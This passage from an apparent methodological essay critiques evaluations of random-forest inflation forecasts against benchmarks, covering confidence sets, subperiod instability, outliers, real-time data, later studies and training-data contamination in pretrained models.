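The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 30% "in terms of mean squared errors", but this figure comes from ratios of root mean squared errors. A ratio of 0.71 therefore means that the MSFE is about 50% lower.

Much of that gain comes from the weak benchmark, a random walk, which forecasts no change in inflation. Medeiros and colleagues note that random walks do not suit stationary data and that inflation was stationary in these years. In their data, the correlation between inflation in one month and the next was only 0.415, and the correlations at lags of 2 to 36 months averaged about 0.01. When the correlation is near zero, a constant forecast equal to average inflation has about half the MSFE of the no-change forecast, so its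 RMSFE ratio is about 0.71.

That is close to the random forest's ratio at every horizon beyond one month, so at those horizons the forest was about as accurate as a forecaster who ignored all 508 predictors but knew what average inflation would be in 1990–2015.

Nobody knew that average in 1990, so it was hard to match. The autoregression's estimation windows included the high inflation of the 1970s, which probably made its estimated mean too high. The twelve-month totals support this explanation, because monthly noise partly cancels over a year while an error in the mean accumulates. For these totals, the autoregression's ratio is 1.22, compared with 0.77 for the forest. Part of the forest's advantage may therefore come from getting the average level of its forecasts about right.

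Medeiros and colleagues argue that low persistence cannot fully explain the random forest's gain over the random walk, because autoregressions and factor models would then have been competitive. The results only partly support this argument. At the twelve monthly horizons, the autoregression achieves 65% to 85% of the forest's reduction in MSFE relative to the random walk. The forest's MSFE is still 13% to 19% below the autoregression's at every one of these horizons, and this comparison better summarizes what the method added.

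The ranking also depends on which price measure is being forecast. For core consumer prices, averages of regressions fitted to resampled data seemed best at shorter horizons, while the random walk and the drifting-mean model were among the best for the three-, six- and twelve-month totals.

### Which methods the tests removed

The shaded cells in the main table of Medeiros and colleagues mark 50% model confidence sets, built with the maximum statistic. Sets with 90% coverage would be at least as large. Even at the 50% level, the sets for five, six and eleven months ahead each contain 19 of the 21 methods. The set for the twelfth month contains only seven, and the set for the twelve-month total contains five. The random forest is in all 15 sets, the autoregression in eight and the random walk in one.

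Pairwise tests look more decisive, with p-values between 0.00 and 0.08 at every horizon when the forest's squared errors are compared with the autoregression's. The two results are compatible because the maximum statistic compares each method with the group average, so an autoregression of middling accuracy can stay in the confidence set and still be clearly less accurate than the best method.

The multi-horizon set, which is based on each method's whole row, excludes more methods. Ten methods have p-values of at least 0.10, including the random forest, ridge regression and the simple average of all the forecasts. The three benchmarks and all the factor models have p-values of 0.00. These p-values are good evidence against the benchmarks, but they do not show that the random forest is better than ridge regression or the average.

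Medeiros and colleagues also report p-values of 0.00 for the forest's uniform superiority over each benchmark, but they used Quaedvlieg's original test, which rejects the null hypothesis too easily. With the correction by Monschang and colleagues, the p-value is the largest one-sided p-value in the row. Against the autoregression this is 0.08, or 0.04 if the published pairwise p-values are two-sided. The claim is still plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than they reported.

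### Two halves of the same table

The supplement to the same paper repeats the analysis for 1990–2000 and 2001–2015. The forest had the lowest RMSFE for 6 of the 15 targets in the first period and 11 in the second. Other methods swapped ranks between the periods, as measured by their multi-horizon MCS p-values. LASSO is a regression that drops most of its predictors, and complete subset regression averages many small regressions with four predictors each.

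| Method | 1990–2000 | 2001–2015 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| LASSO | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Complete subset regression | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoregression | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LASSO is clearly outside the model confidence set in 1990–2000 and well inside it in 2001–2015, while the opposite is true of complete subset regression. For both methods, the full-period result resembles the one for 2001–2015. Monthly inflation had a standard deviation of 0.17% in the first period and 0.32% in the second, and squaring magnifies the difference. The second period has 58% of the months but about 83% of the squared variation around each period's mean, so the results for 1990–2015 mostly reflect the years after 2000.

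Part of the change may come from a slight difference in method rather than from the economy. Medeiros and colleagues used rolling windows of about 30 years for the first period and 41 years for the second.

They also calculated RMSFEs for every run of 48 consecutive months. Compared with the three benchmarks alone, the forest was the most accurate in 69% to 100% of these runs, depending on the horizon. This is reassuring, but neighbouring runs share 47 of their 48 months, and 312 months contain only six separate four-year periods.

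### One month in 2008

In November 2008, a collapse in oil prices lowered consumer prices by 1.8%, a monthly change more than seven standard deviations below average. That month alone accounts for about 18% of the squared variation in inflation over the 26 years.

Such a month can cause two large errors in a no-change (random walk) forecast. The forecast misses the fall itself, and h months later it predicts that prices will fall by 1.8% again. If inflation is then back at its average, a forecaster who predicts the average improves on the random walk by as much in that one month as in about 55 typical months combined.

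Medeiros and colleagues added an indicator variable for the outlier to the models they estimated afterwards. (The text dates the indicator to November 2009, presumably by mistake.) This keeps the outlier from distorting later coefficients, but its squared error still counts in the MSFE. They therefore also report the mean absolute error and the median absolute deviation, which give large errors less weight. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a method's errors from their own median.

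With mean absolute errors, the forest's ratios to the random walk hardly change, ranging from 0.67 to 0.81, so its lead over the random walk does not come from a single month. Its lead over the autoregression is less clear when measured by the median absolute deviation. At twelve months the two models' ratios are 0.58 and 0.60, and at four months the autoregression is slightly ahead. This measure is insensitive to the largest errors and, because it is based on distances from the median error, to constant bias. The forest's advantage over the autoregression therefore probably comes mainly from avoiding bias and very large misses, and less from ordinary month-to-month accuracy.

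The paper's comparison of recessions and expansions is consistent with this. The forest's gains were much larger in recessions, but only 34 of the 312 months were in recession, and the differences were not statistically significant. In periods of high economic uncertainty, its gains over the benchmarks were larger and statistically significant.

### Data as first published

All these results use revised data from a file dated January 2016. Medeiros and colleagues repeated part of the exercise for 2001–2015 with the data vintages available at each date. The next table compares RMSFE ratios for that period, averaged over the 15 targets. The real-time averages are calculated from the published ratios.

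| Method | Revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The random forest and ridge regression lose little of their advantage over the random walk. The adaptive LASSO, a variant that penalises weak predictors more heavily, loses all of it and does worse than the autoregression for 14 of the 15 targets. The paper's conclusion that machine learning methods "clearly outperform" the benchmarks in real time is therefore too general. The adaptive LASSO may do worse because it relies on a few predictors, so a revision to any of them, or a change in which series are available, can change its forecast a lot. The random forest and ridge regression use many series and depend less on any one of them.

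A researcher who uses vintages also has to choose which release counts as the outcome. The first published figure suits someone predicting the next announcement, but someone who cares about what actually happened would use a later one. The choice matters less for consumer prices than for GDP or the spending deflator, because revisions to consumer prices come mostly from new seasonal adjustments.

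### After 2015

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reproduced the main results for 1990–2015. They then added more machine learning methods, data for Canada and the United Kingdom, and observations up to October 2022. In this wider comparison, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The random forest was disappointing during the pandemic and the high inflation of 2020–2022. A stochastic volatility model did better, as did some versions of gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the errors left by earlier trees.

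The likely explanation is that a random forest's forecast is an average of past inflation figures, so it can never exceed the highest month in its training data and in practice stays well below it. If most of the training months come from decades of low inflation, the forest will keep predicting a return to low inflation. A drifting-mean model raises its estimate of the underlying rate as high figures arrive. This flexibility made it less accurate while inflation was stationary but helped when inflation rose sharply.

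The Canadian and British results may contain little evidence about the surge. According to the study's *README for data and replication*, the data for both countries are from March 2022, before inflation peaked in either.

A long evaluation period can hide a failure like this. Suppose a forest's MSFE is 25% below a rival's in the 360 months to December 2019. In the next 34 months, the rival's MSFE triples and the forest's is 50% above the rival's. Over all 394 months, the forest's relative MSFE is 0.92, so the table still shows a gain of 8%, although a forecaster who adopted the forest in 2020 would have done much better with the rival.

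Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, tried to improve the forest and extended the US evaluation period to December 2023. A standard forest gives every tree the same weight. Beck and Wolf instead choose the weights that minimise the estimated MSFE, and they allow negative weights so that the errors of similar trees can offset each other. They estimate the trees' errors mainly from recent months, with about 86% of the weight on the latest twelve. They report that the hedged forest consistently beat the standard one.

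This suggests that equal weights can be improved on, but it does not show whether the standard forest has regained its lead over simple benchmarks, because the main comparison is between forests. The evaluation is also not a fresh test, since Beck and Wolf chose the random forest for its win in 1990–2015, and those years make up 312 of their 408 months.

For US year-on-year consumer price inflation, path averages, the method also used in the Dutch study, had a lower RMSFE than direct forecasts at one month (0.3 compared with 0.8 percentage points) and at six months (1.0 compared with 1.4). At twelve months, their RMSFE was slightly higher, at 1.8 compared with 1.7. This pattern would be expected if the advantage comes from having published data for some of the twelve months that the inflation rate covers, because at a twelve-month horizon none of those months has been published.

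Rankings depend on the period in other countries too, as the Dutch results for headline inflation showed. *Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models before and after March 2020 and finds no consistent winner, although tree-based methods did best under some conditions. The random forest still belongs in the candidate set for inflation, but its record up to 2015 does not justify leaving out the alternatives.

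### Looking inside the average

The simplest remedy is to print the table separately for two or three subperiods. The researcher should choose the boundaries before seeing the errors, for example at a change in monetary policy or the start of the pandemic. With enough freedom to move the boundaries, almost any method can be made to win somewhere. Each subperiod also has fewer months, so its confidence sets will usually be larger. As with two horizons, a method's move into or out of the set does not by itself show a change in relative accuracy. The direct test compares its average loss differential in the two periods:

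t = (mean in period 1 − mean in period 2) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two means, and the formula treats the periods as independent.

A plot of cumulative loss differentials needs no boundaries. For each month, the researcher adds up all the differentials so far:

C(t) = d(ij,1) + d(ij,2) + … + d(ij,t)

The line rises while method j is more accurate and falls while method i is. For the six imaginary months in the first section, the values are 0.75, 0.75, −0.50, 2.50, 2.50 and 3.50, with the largest jump in April. A steady slope means that the gain came from many months, and a single step means that it came from one. If the line rises for ten years and then falls, method j has lost its advantage. In most papers, one such plot for each important pair of methods would be more useful than another decimal place in the ratios.

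The eye easily finds turning points in random data, however. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a formal check in 2010, the fluctuation test. It calculates a statistic for every run of m consecutive months:

F = √m × (mean differential in the run) ÷ σ

Here σ is the long-run standard deviation of the differentials, estimated from the whole evaluation period and allowing for correlation over time. The null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally accurate at every date. Because the researcher looks for the largest |F| among many runs, the critical value at the 5% level is higher than the usual 1.96. It is about 3.2 if each run covers a fifth of the evaluation period and about 2.8 if each covers half.

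Suppose that method A's average loss is 0.5 lower than B's for 120 months and 0.5 higher for the next 120. The loss differentials have a standard deviation of 1.0 over the whole period and no further correlation over time. Their average is zero, so an ordinary test detects no difference and both methods stay in the confidence set. With runs of 48 months, F is about 3.5 in A's favour early on and about 3.5 in B's favour later, so the fluctuation test detects the change.

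The test is much weaker at long horizons. If overlapping twelve-month forecasts multiply the long-run variance by eight, as in the earlier random-walk example, F falls to about 1.2 and the test does not detect the same reversal. The test also compares only two methods at a time, so a researcher who applies it to every pair and horizon again has to run hundreds of tests. It works best for one or two comparisons chosen in advance, such as the leading method against the benchmark.

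### Models that may have seen the outcomes

None of these checks helps if a method's training data included the outcomes. This is a risk with forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series, as Carriero and colleagues explained, and with language models. A language model trained on news reports from 2022 may use what they said about the surge in inflation, even if the researcher gives it data only up to 2020. Its errors for 2021 and 2022 would then partly reflect recall of the outcomes as well as forecasting ability.

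A contaminated model also affects the other rows of the table. Its artificially small errors can push uncontaminated methods out of the confidence set, and they lower the best MSFE, against which readers judge the other methods.

A forecast is valid for scoring a model only if both the outcome and the forecast date fall outside the model's training data. Suppose the training data end in December 2025. A twelve-month forecast made with data to March 2025 is about March 2026, which the model cannot have seen. But the model may have seen data for April to December 2025, which no forecaster had in March 2025. The first valid twelve-month forecast therefore uses data to December 2025 and is about December 2026. With outcomes available to October 2026, a researcher would have ten valid one-month forecasts, five valid six-month forecasts and no valid twelve-month forecasts.

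A record this short cannot support a confidence set. The alternative is to retrain the model for each forecast date using only the data available then, as Carriero and colleagues did. If that takes too much computation, the pretrained model should be left out of the main candidate set and reported in a separate table that covers only valid months.
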